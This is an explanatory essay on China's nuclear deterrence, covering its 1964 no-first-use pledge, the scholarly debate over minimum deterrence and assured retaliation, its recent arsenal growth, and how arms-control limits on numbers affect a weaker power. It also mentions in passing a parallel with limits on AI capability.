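# China's Minimum Deterrence, No First Use and Reluctance to Accept Arms Limits, from Nuclear Weapons to AI

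## What is nuclear deterrence, and how did China come to have a small arsenal?

China exploded its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to be the first to use one. For the next half century it kept no more than a few hundred warheads, while the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands, and it stayed out of the treaties that capped those two countries' forces. Writers often call China's approach minimum deterrence, the view that being able to retaliate with a few nuclear weapons is enough to prevent an attack, however many the opponent has. This history also bears on how China, which trails the United States in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), would regard an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become.

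### Deterrence and survival

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making a would-be attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. One or two nuclear weapons can destroy a city, so a weak state may deter a far stronger one even with no prospect of winning a war against it.

The threat of retaliation works only if some weapons would survive a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. A state that can absorb such an attack and still hit back with nuclear weapons has a second-strike capability. This capability depends on survivability, the chance that a weapon is still usable after a first strike.

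Take an invented case. A state has 20 missiles on launch pads that its enemy has located, and each missile has a 5 per cent chance of surviving a first strike. On average one missile survives. The chance that none survives, if each missile's fate is independent of the others', is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 per cent, and a reckless attacker might take that bet. Now let the state move the same 20 missiles into tunnels and raise each one's chance to 50 per cent. Ten survive on average, and the chance that none does falls to about one in a million, though the state has not built a single extra weapon. (The assumption of independence flatters the defender, since an enemy who obtains a map of the tunnels may find all the missiles at once.)

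In 1979 the Communist Party's Central Committee decided to build a network of tunnels for the missile force, the "underground Great Wall", according to the Chinese scholar Liping Xia (2016) in *China's Nuclear Doctrine*. The tunnels run hundreds of metres beneath mountains, and crews can move missiles through them by rail and truck and prepare a launch out of sight of satellites. The builders finished in the summer of 1995, and Xia dates a reliable second-strike capability from that year. This implies that China lacked one for its first three decades as a nuclear power, a notable concession from a writer sympathetic to Chinese policy. Missiles on road vehicles and submarines have since added to the protection. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, tracks the world's arsenals. In its latest survey, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026)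 judge that not even a large nuclear power could stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles.

Opacity, meaning deliberate secrecy about the number and location of weapons, is also an inexpensive way to protect a small force. An attacker cannot aim at a missile it has not found, and if it does not know whether the enemy has 100 missiles or 200, it cannot be sure it has hit them all. This secrecy also makes the force difficult to bring into an arms control treaty, because such treaties usually begin with a count of each side's weapons.

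### What arms control covers

Arms control means limiting, by agreement or by promise, the weapons that rival states hold or what they do with them. The term covers very different measures.

New START, an American–Russian treaty that has now expired, capped the number of long-range, or strategic, warheads and launchers each country could deploy. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, point out that treaties that limit weapon numbers have traditionally not covered stored warheads or shorter-range weapons, and have not required countries to destroy any warheads.

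Test bans make new warheads harder to develop, because a state has less reason to trust a design it cannot test, but they do not reduce existing stocks. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in Moscow that banned tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The later Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere.

Rules of conduct govern how states handle the weapons they already have. In September 2024, for example, China told the United States, France and some other countries in advance that it would test-launch an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island, though Kristensen and colleagues note that it did not tell Japan or the Philippines. The warning made the governments that received it less likely to mistake the test for an attack, but it did not reduce the number of Chinese warheads.

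A declaratory measure is a promise about intentions or conduct rather than a limit on what a state possesses. The best-known example is no first use, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless attacked with them first. Nobody can verify that promise by counting weapons, so outsiders look for indirect signs in a state's nuclear force. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whom Xia quotes, argues that a state that means to keep such a promise will build a smaller, simpler arsenal and keep it on low alert. By most accounts, China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. This fits a plan to use them only in retaliation, but it is weak proof because crews can put warheads on missiles during a crisis.

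### American threats and Soviet help

China faced American nuclear threats for years before it had a bomb. In August 1946 Mao Zedong, the Communist leader, dismissed the weapon as a "paper tiger" that American reactionaries used to frighten people. Some of his generals were more worried. When Mao proposed sending troops into the Korean War in 1950, Lin Biao raised the possibility of atomic bombs on Chinese cities and refused the command. Shortly after the Chinese army entered the war, President Truman threatened at a press conference to use nuclear weapons. He had already sent the non-nuclear parts of ten bombs to Guam. Eisenhower, who inherited the war in 1953, also prepared to use nuclear weapons but found no practical way to do so on the battlefield. According to *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait Part I* (2020), a history that draws on Chinese and Soviet archives, these threats led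 China's leaders to look more seriously into building a bomb. Because no attack followed, the threats also confirmed Mao's belief that the main effect of nuclear weapons was psychological.

The United States made nuclear threats again over Taiwan, where the defeated Nationalist government had taken refuge under American protection. Between 1954 and 1958 Communist and Nationalist forces fought over small islands near the Chinese coast. Eisenhower obtained the consent of Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist president, to use nuclear weapons, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff chose targets, and Vice President Nixon and Secretary of State Dulles made the threat in public. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought nuclear war was more likely in those years than during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American officials were convinced that they had deterred an invasion of Taiwan. According to the archival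 history, however, Chinese leaders never intended to invade in that period. The disagreement matters for the theory of deterrence but hardly for the origins of the Chinese programme, because both sides accept that the United States made the threats.

China first got the means to build a bomb from the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, date the start of this help to October 1954, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to help China develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The Soviets built a research reactor and a cyclotron in China, joined in the search for uranium and trained Chinese scientists. Mao intended from the outset to build a weapons programme on this help. The Soviets began helping with weapons themselves in 1957, after rivals tried to remove Khrushchev and Mao promptly backed him. They helped with uranium enrichment, plutonium, warhead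 design and missiles, and in October 1957 they agreed to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb.

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, a Nationalist-held island, without telling Moscow first, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with the bomb. China also failed to hand over a captured American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. In June 1959 Moscow went back on its promise to send the teaching model, which never arrived, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home.

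Historians disagree about why Khrushchev helped China's nuclear programme and then stopped. Victor Gobarev, writing in 1999, argued that Khrushchev helped because he sincerely believed in world revolution, and stopped because he feared Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia give more weight to Khrushchev's need for allies in the struggles at home, a need that had passed by 1959. China lost its only supplier partway through the work. Equipment failed to arrive, designs were incomplete, and managers postponed many projects. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed the programme considerably, but came far too late to stop it and may even have hardened Mao's resolve to have an independent force.

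### The test and the statement of 16 October 1964

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The same day, the government issued the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), which is the founding text of Chinese nuclear policy.

Much of the statement condemns the United States. It accuses Washington of "nuclear blackmail" and cites the American submarines, armed with nuclear missiles, then patrolling from the Taiwan Strait to the Mediterranean and the Atlantic. Given the events of the 1950s, the charge had some substance. The statement repeats Mao's line that the atom bomb is a paper tiger, denies that weapons decide wars, and says China's aim is "to break the nuclear monopoly of the nuclear powers and to eliminate ...". Those two goals seem at odds, and the statement links them with an argument about pride: "They have it and you don't, and so they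 are very haughty." Once the nuclear powers' opponents also had the bomb, it argues, threats would lose their force and abolition would become more likely.

China pledged in one sentence that it would "never at any time and under any circumstances" use nuclear weapons first. The wording makes no exception for a losing war, a conventional attack or Taiwan.

In the statement, the Chinese Government proposed a summit of all the countries of the world to discuss the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons. As a first step, the summit should agree that the nuclear powers, and countries about to become nuclear powers, would not use the weapons against each other, non-nuclear countries or nuclear-free zones. The proposal combined a declaratory measure for immediate adoption with total disarmament at some later date, and included nothing in between. The pledge would have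 removed the threat that China most feared while leaving every arsenal the same size. The government dismissed the one recent limited agreement, the Moscow test ban, as "a big fraud" that preserved the monopoly of three powers and tied everyone else's hands. China often approached later treaties in the same way.

The next day Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, sent the proposal and the pledge to heads of government around the world, according to *Appeal by China* (1964) in the New Zealand newspaper Press. In *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* (1964), President Johnson confirmed that American instruments had detected a low-yield explosion but said its "military significance should not be overestimated".

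China gave up almost nothing in 1964 when it pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, because using its single bomb first against a country with more than 29,000 warheads would have invited its own destruction. The government repeated the pledge in nearly the same words in a white paper of late 2025, when China had some 600 warheads by outside estimates, and this is better evidence that it was serious.

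### How small the arsenal was

The table below gives warheads in military stockpiles, excluding weapons awaiting dismantlement wherever the sources allow. The American figures up to 2020 are official figures from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Chinese figures are all outside estimates, because China has never published the size of its arsenal. The Chinese and Soviet figures for 1964 come from a table by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who have long compiled such data, reposted by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP India as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. Those for 1975 to 2020 come from the Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. All the figures for 2026 come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running estimate by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) at the Federation of American Scientists.

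| Year | China | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | American warheads for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1 | 29,463 | 5,221 | 29,463 |
| 1975 | 180 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 153 |
| 1985 | 222 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 105 |
| 2005 | 235 | 8,360 | 7,000 | 36 |
| 2020 | 350 | 3,750 | 4,310 | 11 |
| 2026 | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 6 |

China's arsenal has grown quickly since about 2020, when it began building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. China now has more than 600 warheads.

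The figures in the Chinese column are less reliable than their precision suggests. Norris and Kristensen long estimated that China had about 400 warheads, then cut their estimate to 200 in 2006 after receiving new information. Their older table lists 425 for 1985, nearly twice the figure above. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but no arsenal of that size appeared. The newest figure is also uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and they found no widespread loading of missiles there in commercial satellite images. Outsiders also learned the programme's history late, as former weapons scientists began to publish their recollections only in the 1990s. Hui Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and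 Testing* (2025) draws on these recollections, and the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026) describes it as a revision of the standard accounts.

No plausible error changes the general picture, though. Kristensen and Norris estimate that the world had built about 125,000 nuclear warheads by 2013, and that China had built about 610 of them. China's late start, poor economy and loss of Soviet help partly explain its small share, but they fit the early years better than the later ones. Despite these handicaps, China went from one warhead to about 180 in eleven years. Over the next forty years, as it grew far richer, it added only about 80 more, and it reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s. A government that wanted thousands of warheads would not have stopped there, so much of the explanation must be what China's leaders thought the weapons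 were for.

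## Why did China's leaders think a small force and a no-first-use pledge were enough?

Although China relied on retaliation, for about three decades it did not make protecting its missiles its first priority. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, an article on which much later work builds, Fravel and Medeiros (2010) ask why China's leaders accepted for so long a force that a first strike might have destroyed.

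By their figures, which are lower than those in the table above, China had perhaps 75 warheads and some tens of bombs ten years after its first test, and at most about 151 warheads in 1985. Crews kept most of the missiles in caves. To fire one, they had to roll it out, stand it upright and pump in liquid fuel, which was slow and left it exposed. The DF-5, the first Chinese missile able to reach Washington or Moscow, entered service in the early 1980s, and a decade later China reportedly had four of them, in fixed silos. Its bombers stood in the open and could reach only Japan and the Russian Far East. Its one missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol. China had no warning system for incoming missiles, and it sent orders over radio links that a first strike could have cut. Such a strike was a real danger, since the Soviet Union had openly threatened China's nuclear sites in the summer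 of 1969.

Fravel and Medeiros offer two explanations. China's leaders believed a small retaliatory force would deter any attacker, and China's armed forces were for a long time unable to develop a more demanding strategy.

### What the leaders believed

Mao and Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, both thought nuclear weapons were of little use for fighting wars. Mao concluded after Hiroshima that atomic bombs alone could not settle a war or make Japan surrender. Marshal Ye Jianying pointed out in 1961 that terrain, climate and the course of a battle all restricted their use. By the mid-1970s, Deng thought the superpowers had so many bombs that neither would readily use one first, and even a world war might stay conventional.

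China's leaders wanted the bomb to deter nuclear attack and to stand up to threats. During the Korean War, Mao wrote that if the Americans used atomic bombs, China could only let them, because it had none. In 1956 he argued that a country needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. Zhou Enlai thought in 1955 that states might acquire atomic weapons and then be afraid to use them, as had happened with chemical weapons after the First World War.

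Neither purpose seemed to require many bombs. A few months after the first test, Mao asked the American journalist Edgar Snow, "What would we do with so many?" According to Richard Nixon's memoirs, Mao told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six atomic bombs, nobody could bomb his cities. Deng gave the fullest version of the argument to the Canadian prime minister in 1983: "If they want to destroy us, they themselves will also suffer some retaliation." Deng was threatening enough damage to make an attack not worthwhile, rather than the destruction of the Soviet Union.

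On these premises, China has no reason to match its opponent's numbers. If losing a few cities already outweighs anything an attacker could gain, more warheads don't help the attacker unless they can destroy Chinese missiles before launch. China can counter that threat by protecting the missiles it has. Once enough of them would survive an attack, building more is expensive and adds little to deterrence.

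Chinese leaders themselves concluded that a small force was enough if it could retaliate. In 1978 Deng said that strategic weapons should be "few but capable" and improve with each generation, and he told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing them once it had the power to counterattack. In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, soon to be defence minister, said the missiles must first be able to survive a surprise attack, then be reliable, and then be quicker for crews to prepare. Precision was less urgent, and China did not aim to compare its numbers with the enemy's.

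Fravel and Medeiros admit that the evidence has gaps. No leader defined unacceptable damage or explained why a few warheads would inflict it. They infer that the leaders set the threshold for such damage low because the leaders spoke so consistently of a small force. Many of the remarks also come from conversations with foreign guests, to whom a Chinese leader had good reason to sound modest. Deng's guideline of 1978 and Zhang's speech of 1981 are stronger evidence because both men were addressing their own side. But in 1981 Deng also said of the other nuclear powers that "we will have more if they have more", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their numbers do not matter.

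### Why nobody wrote a doctrine

From 1966 the Cultural Revolution, Mao's decade-long political upheaval, brought the army's colleges and research institutes almost to a halt. The Academy of Military Sciences had 1,000 staff before the upheaval and an authorised strength of 300 by 1969. A generation of officers received no formal education in strategy, so the scientists who built the weapons turned the general remarks of Mao and Deng into plans for particular missiles. The missile force, then called the Second Artillery, only looked after the equipment. It opened its first research office on strategy at its headquarters in 1978 and produced what was probably the army's first systematic study of nuclear operations in the mid-1980s, more than twenty years after the first nuclear test.

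Secrecy and ideology kept the discussion narrow. Many missile officers could not tell even their families what they specialised in, and soldiers, scientists and diplomats rarely compared notes. In an army that belonged to the party, nobody questioned the military thought of Mao or Deng. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, was also awkward because it suggests frightening someone into submission with overwhelming force, which in the official view was what the superpowers did. It does not appear in Mao's selected military works. After an internal debate in the 1980s, strategists could use the word among themselves, but in public China continued to oppose nuclear deterrence until 1996.

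This explains well why China had no detailed plan for using its weapons. It explains less well why China had so few, because the scientists had great influence over what China bought and no obvious reason to want fewer weapons.

The obvious alternative explanation is that China was too poor to build a larger force. Fravel and Medeiros reply that defence took between 14 and 26 per cent of government spending from 1967 to 1982, and that China had finished developing two medium-range missiles, the DF-3 and DF-4, which it could have built in quantity but did not. By the mid-1980s it had also developed a neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon suited to stopping Soviet tank columns, but it never deployed it. This evidence shows that China could have had more missiles of the kinds it already made, but not that it could have had a force able to survive an attack, which needed solid-fuelled missiles on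 road vehicles and quiet submarines. China began to field long-range, road-mobile, solid-fuelled missiles only in the 2000s, and its problems with submarines lasted even longer.

The 1990s are a better test of whether the leaders' beliefs or organisational constraints shaped nuclear strategy, because China gained money and expertise at the same time. The army rewrote almost all its conventional doctrine and raised its stock of conventional missiles from a few hundred to perhaps 1,500. But the nuclear force grew slowly, and the new manuals still described only one nuclear operation, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack. The strategy stayed the same after the organisational constraints had largely gone, which suggests that the leaders' beliefs mattered more, at least until 2010.

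### How no first use fits

The pledge of 1964 follows easily from this way of thinking. A state that plans to use nuclear weapons first needs weapons for the battlefield, or enough accurate missiles to destroy the enemy's forces, and it must be ready to fire before the enemy does. A state that will only retaliate can manage with a few inaccurate missiles, because its targets are cities, which are large and do not move. It can also choose when to retaliate, so it can keep its warheads in storage. Chinese planners sum this up as *houfa zhiren*, striking after the enemy has struck. Xia explains that missile units stay at the lowest of three levels of readiness in peacetime, and that only the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can send a launch order.

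First use remained a bad option for China long after it had more than one bomb. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) quotes Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese major general who specialises in nuclear policy. She thinks China would gain nothing by threatening nuclear war to keep American forces out of a fight over Taiwan, because the United States has the weapons to control and dominate escalation. This makes China's pledge more believable against the United States than any appeal to Chinese morality could. The reasoning holds only while China remains much weaker than the United States.

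A state that pledges no first use needs fewer missiles, and they can be less accurate and less ready to launch, but the pledge makes a small force harder to sustain in one respect. The state can't fire the missiles it expects to lose before an attack destroys them, so enough must survive for it to retaliate. China's force lacked that survivability.

Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on Chinese nuclear forces, took the title of *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2004) from Marshal Nie Rongzhen, one of the leaders of the weapons programme. Nie wrote that China needed the bomb to have the minimum means of reprisal if imperialists attacked it with nuclear weapons. Lewis reduces Chinese thinking to two judgments. The first is that a small number of warheads deters nuclear attack regardless of the size of the opposing forces. The second is that losing control of forces on alert is a greater danger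 to China than a disarming surprise attack. If Chinese leaders held the second view, they knowingly accepted the vulnerability that puzzled Fravel and Medeiros.

Lewis supports this view with a general argument that, at some point, extra readiness creates more danger than it removes. Spending on deterrence brings diminishing returns. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, predicted in 1953 that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not in any deep strategic sense offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. A large force ready to fire at short notice is also a complicated organisation, and therefore prone to accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied American false alarms and near misses and concluded that such arsenals had made deliberate war less likely but accidental war more likely. Lewis counted about 80 operational Chinese warheads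 in 2004, all for land-based missiles and all off alert. He took this steady pattern as a sign of choice, since China had long had the means to build more.

Fravel and Medeiros object that Lewis infers what Chinese leaders believed from the size of their force. Explaining the force by those beliefs would then be circular, but the leaders' own words provide separate evidence. The quotations Fravel and Medeiros collected support the claim that the leaders thought a small force was enough. They contain much less about the danger of keeping forces on alert, beyond a long-standing insistence on central control, so that part of Lewis's account remains a plausible guess.

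### What to call the strategy

Scholars use several names for forces of this kind, and the differences affect how one reads China's later growth.

| Term | What the force must be able to do | What decides its size |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum deterrence | Hit a few cities in reply | A low number, whatever the opponent has |
| Assured retaliation | Survive a first strike and inflict damage the opponent finds unacceptable | The opponent's ability to destroy or intercept missiles |
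| Limited deterrence | Fight and control a nuclear war at every stage | The number and variety of military targets |
| Assured destruction | Destroy the opponent's society even after a first strike | The opponent's population and industry |

The second and the last of these differ less than their names suggest. Christensen (2012) points out in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Evolution* that mutual deterrence between the superpowers required each to be able to threaten the other with unacceptable damage, not to wipe it out. What counts as unacceptable is subjective. Mao and Deng assumed that the threshold was low, while American and Soviet planners assumed that it was high, or at least built their forces as if it were.

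Fravel and Medeiros reject the term "minimum deterrence" for China because it implies a fixed number of weapons aimed only at cities. China never committed to a number, and its military textbooks list enemy forces and transport networks as targets, as well as cities. Cunningham and Fravel add that China's view of how much is enough has always depended on what the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, could do.

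On a strict reading of minimum deterrence, a large increase in the arsenal would mean that China had changed its strategy. Assured retaliation allows the arsenal to grow to whatever level the opponent's missiles and defences seem to require. It is a more accurate description but harder to test, because it is hard to say how large an arsenal would have to be to refute it. The term also fits the first thirty years poorly, since Chinese retaliation was far from assured. A better description of China in 1970 is "first-strike uncertainty", the term preferred by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, which means that an attacker holds back because it cannot be sure of destroying every missile.

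The Chinese government first named its nuclear strategy in a 2006 defence white paper, which called it a "self-defensive nuclear strategy". The strategy rests on counterattack in self-defence and "limited development" of nuclear weapons, and aims for a "lean and effective" force. None of these phrases commits China to a number of weapons. Chinese scholars disagree about the right label almost as much as foreigners do. Li Bin of Tsinghua University describes the strategy as countering nuclear coercion, Shen Dingli and Yao Yunzhu as a type of minimum deterrence, and Chu Shulong and Rong Yu as "dynamic minimum deterrence". In 2001 strategists at the Academy of Military Sciences distinguished maximum, minimum and moderate deterrence. They described moderate deterrence as a "sufficient and effective" force, which closely resembles how the army usually describes China's own force.

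### The argument for limited deterrence

In *China's New "Old Thinking"* (1995), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston drew on what Chinese officers were writing for one another. He reported that over the previous five to ten years, strategists had developed a concept of limited deterrence that was quite different from Mao's reliance on a few bombs. They thought China could prevent a nuclear war by being able to fight one, inflicting costly damage at every stage of escalation to deny the enemy victory. This would require more warheads, including short-range ones, and mobile missiles that could hit military targets accurately and get past missile defences. China would also need satellites to warn of attack and some missile defence. It had almost none of these capabilities, and Johnston, extrapolating from the writings, predicted that it would visibly try to acquire them over the next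 decade or so.

The following year, in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (1996), he judged that China was technically able to double or triple its force. He had found no explicit endorsement of minimum deterrence, and no explicit rejection of limited deterrence, in the many restricted sources he cited. Some of the writers also worried that no first use would force China to absorb a nuclear attack, or a devastating conventional one, before it could reply. Other Chinese experts, from within the weapons programme, doubted that China had even a minimum deterrent against the United States.

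Johnston's evidence seriously challenged the idea of a settled Chinese belief in a small nuclear force, because it came from what officers told each other rather than what leaders told visitors. He acknowledged that the most secret documents might contain different views, and that he had found no evidence of how the people who thought about doctrine were connected to the people who set budgets.

According to Fravel and Medeiros, who cite correspondence with Johnston, China discussed a move to limited deterrence and rejected it. The idea had the most appeal in the missile force, but senior civilian leaders and the top nuclear scientists had the final say. The shift did not happen in the decade when Johnston had expected it, and the only nuclear operation in army textbooks from 2000, 2001 and 2006 is the counterstrike.

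The idea of limited deterrence did not disappear, however. In 2016 Xia still counted it among four schools of thought that have influenced Chinese doctrine, and some items on the 1990s list have since appeared in official plans. In 2015 the government announced that it would improve early warning, rapid reaction and the ability to penetrate missile defences. All of these are useful to a retaliatory force, so they do not show that limited deterrence prevailed. Fravel and Medeiros thought it would be stronger evidence if China put several warheads on each missile, or put nuclear warheads on its new medium-range missiles for roles the old ones did not have. China soon began to do the first. Cunningham and Fravel report an estimate that it had converted ten of its twenty DF-5s to carry three warheads each, though they interpret this as a response to American missile defences.

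### Doubts about the pledge

Foreign analysts who doubt China's no-first-use pledge have in mind the Soviet Union, which made the same promise in 1982 while planning to do otherwise. Johnston noted that a few Chinese experts also considered such pledges empty, and particularly doubted Russia's pledge to China, while others thought that separating warheads from missiles could make a pledge verifiable.

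Xia describes the main American doubts about the no-first-use pledge. In 2010 the Pentagon asked whether it covered a nuclear strike on territory that China regards as its own, a demonstration shot, or a high-altitude explosion. The Pentagon also noted that some Chinese officers wanted exceptions, such as when a conventional attack threatened the survival of the nuclear force or the regime, but it saw no sign that the leadership would agree. Larry Wortzel, an American analyst of the Chinese army, found that the pledge was widely accepted at all levels but that nuclear strategists, especially younger ones, were impatient with it. When the government left the pledge out of a 2013 white paper, some American experts concluded that China was abandoning the policy, but the 2015 white paper included the pledge again.

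Some of the sceptics' evidence is thin. Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, argued that the pledge did not apply to Taiwan because a Chinese ambassador had said in 2006 that China would "do the business at any cost" if the island declared independence. The ambassador did not mention nuclear weapons in the words Schneider quoted. A senior officer did say in 2005 that China would use nuclear weapons if it were losing a conventional war over Taiwan, but the government distanced itself from him.

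The best evidence that the pledge is real comes from texts the army writes for its own officers. Fravel and Medeiros found that these texts, some of them restricted to military readers, assume that China's nuclear campaign begins after it has suffered a nuclear attack. But a 2004 manual for the missile force, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, teaches that publicly lowering the nuclear threshold is one way to deter conventional attacks on nuclear sites and other major targets. Only the party leadership could order such a change.

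In 2014, Cunningham and Fravel interviewed military and civilian experts in Beijing about cases like this. They also read more than sixty articles from a Chinese military journal that earlier studies had not used. They could not interview anyone who planned or carried out operations in the missile force.

They found that China deliberately left some questions open. The most important was what it would do if the United States attacked its nuclear missiles with conventional weapons. Such an attack could disarm China without breaking the nuclear taboo, and under a literal reading of the pledge, a nuclear reply would be first use. Experts told them the government had decided on its response and would not reveal it. Some thought China might retaliate with nuclear weapons if the attack spread radiation or destroyed its ability to strike back. Fewer would say how China would respond to an attack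 on its command posts.

The experts also disagreed about launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles, before any explode. Strategists at the Academy of Military Sciences argued in 2013 that this was consistent with no first use, since the enemy would already have launched. Several of the people Cunningham and Fravel met thought it would break the promise. One objected that China's force was too small to use up in a hurried counterattack, and that radars on its own soil would give it little time and could not show whether the missiles were heading for nuclear or conventional targets. Launch on warning would also mean giving local commanders advance authority to fire, the loss of control that, in Lewis's account, Chinese leaders feared most.

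Cunningham and Fravel think the vagueness of China's pledge has a purpose. If American commanders cannot be sure that China would hold back its nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on its missiles, they may leave the missiles alone, and China can manage with fewer of them. But the vagueness could also lead an American government to stop believing the pledge, giving it more reason to build missile defences and, in a crisis, to strike early. Or the government might dismiss the vagueness as a bluff, and China would have lost some trust without gaining any protection. Most of the Chinese experts were not much troubled by this, because they thought that neither country would have enough at stake in a likely crisis to risk nuclear war. Cunningham and Fravel thought these experts underestimated how much the United States would care about its allies.

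The evidence from low alert has since weakened. In its summary of *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025*, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that Chinese submarines now patrol continuously with nuclear weapons on board. The submarines cannot hit the continental United States from the waters where they operate, but the warheads they carry cannot be in storage apart from their missiles. The patrols are consistent with the no-first-use pledge because submarines at sea are well suited to retaliation. However, outsiders can no longer cite separate storage of the entire force as evidence that China intends to keep the pledge.

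### The forecast of modest growth

Cunningham and Fravel expected China to keep its strategy and enlarge its force only a little. In 2015 about 40 Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States and another 20 could reach Alaska or Hawaii, carrying roughly 83 warheads in all. Some of the people they interviewed saw no need for a considerable increase, and others thought the number of such missiles might reach 100 or 200. China was unlikely to "dramatically increase" its force, they wrote in a summary for policymakers, *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*. Five years earlier Fravel and Medeiros had seen little evidence that China planned an arsenal of, say, more than 500 warheads.

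China passed 500 warheads within fifteen years of that judgment. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, described its arsenal as probably the fastest-growing of the world's nine. General Anthony Cotton, then head of American strategic forces, said in 2025 that China had outpaced every American estimate (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). But the 2025 Pentagon assessment reports slower production through 2024. Even the projected maximum of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035 (Breaking Defense, 2025) would be less than a third of either the Russian or the American total today. In long-range land-based missiles, however, China could match one of the two countries by the end of this decade.

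So the forecast of the arsenal's size was wrong, but it is harder to say whether the forecast of China's strategy was wrong too. Cunningham and Fravel had warned that effective American missile defences would leave China with few options except a larger force. One Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue with Americans wanted China to have 100 more missiles than the United States had interceptors, however many that was. Someone who reasons this way could want a great many missiles solely for retaliation. The larger mistake may have been to assume that China would keep fearing the cost of an arms race more than the risks of a crisis.

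Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, instead attributes the growth largely to a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports that he also sees a wish to undermine America's confidence in its overall dominance. If he is right, Chinese leaders now value warheads for the impression they make as well as for their ability to hit cities in retaliation. Mao and Deng also wanted the bomb to stop others from bullying China, but they thought a few would be enough. Zhao concludes that Chinese thinking was never as distinctive as outsiders supposed. He also notes that many senior officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy. That would help explain the failed forecast, because the experts foreign scholars could interview may not have known what was coming.

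Chinese officials say their nuclear policy has not changed. In June 2026, after a Swedish research institute reported further growth in China's nuclear forces, Defence Ministry spokesman Chen Xi said that China follows a strategy of self-defence and keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security", according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). The government used almost the same words in its 2015 white paper, before most of the growth, so the phrase evidently does not limit the size of the force.

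Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, gave a fuller reply at the United Nations on 16 October 2026. He said China's no-first-use policy had not changed and would not change, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026). He argued that in present conditions openness about intentions and policy matters most, and that China's promise not to strike first is the most meaningful form of it. This position is consistent for a country that protects its missiles partly by concealing them. But foreign governments would have to accept a promise in place of a warhead count, and those that doubt the promise want the count because they cannot check China's intentions.

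## How can a limit on numbers lock in a weaker power's disadvantage?

The Chinese government suspects that strong states use arms control to undermine the security of weak ones, as the Australian scholar Ramesh Thakur noted in The Japan Times in 2020. This suspicion is hard to reconcile with the belief that a few weapons are enough. If 20 missiles deter any attacker, China loses nothing it needs under a treaty that holds it at 20 and its rival at 2,000. The suspicion makes sense only if a treaty could lower the chance that some of the 20 survive a first strike, or could stop China from building more when something else lowers that chance. Only some limits would have either effect.

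### A freeze, a proportional cut and a common ceiling

Suppose one side has 20 missiles and the other has 2,000, with one warhead on each. Cunningham and Fravel estimate that China had about twenty missiles able to reach the continental United States in the mid-1990s. If each of the 20 missiles independently has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a first strike, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls this probability "first strike uncertainty".

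In this example the missiles survive because they are hard to find, not because the attacker runs out of weapons. The attacker can fire ten missiles at each target and still have 1,800 in reserve, so removing part of that reserve does not make the 20 any safer.

A freeze holds each side at its present level, so the weaker side's position does not change. A proportional cut reduces each side by the same percentage. If both sides halve their forces, to 1,000 missiles and 10, the ratio is still 100 to 1, and the attacker can still fire ten missiles at each target and have 900 left. But if each of the weaker side's missiles has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives falls to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. A common ceiling sets the same maximum for both sides. With a ceiling of 200, the stronger side must give up 1,800 missiles, while the weaker side gives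 up none and may build another 180.

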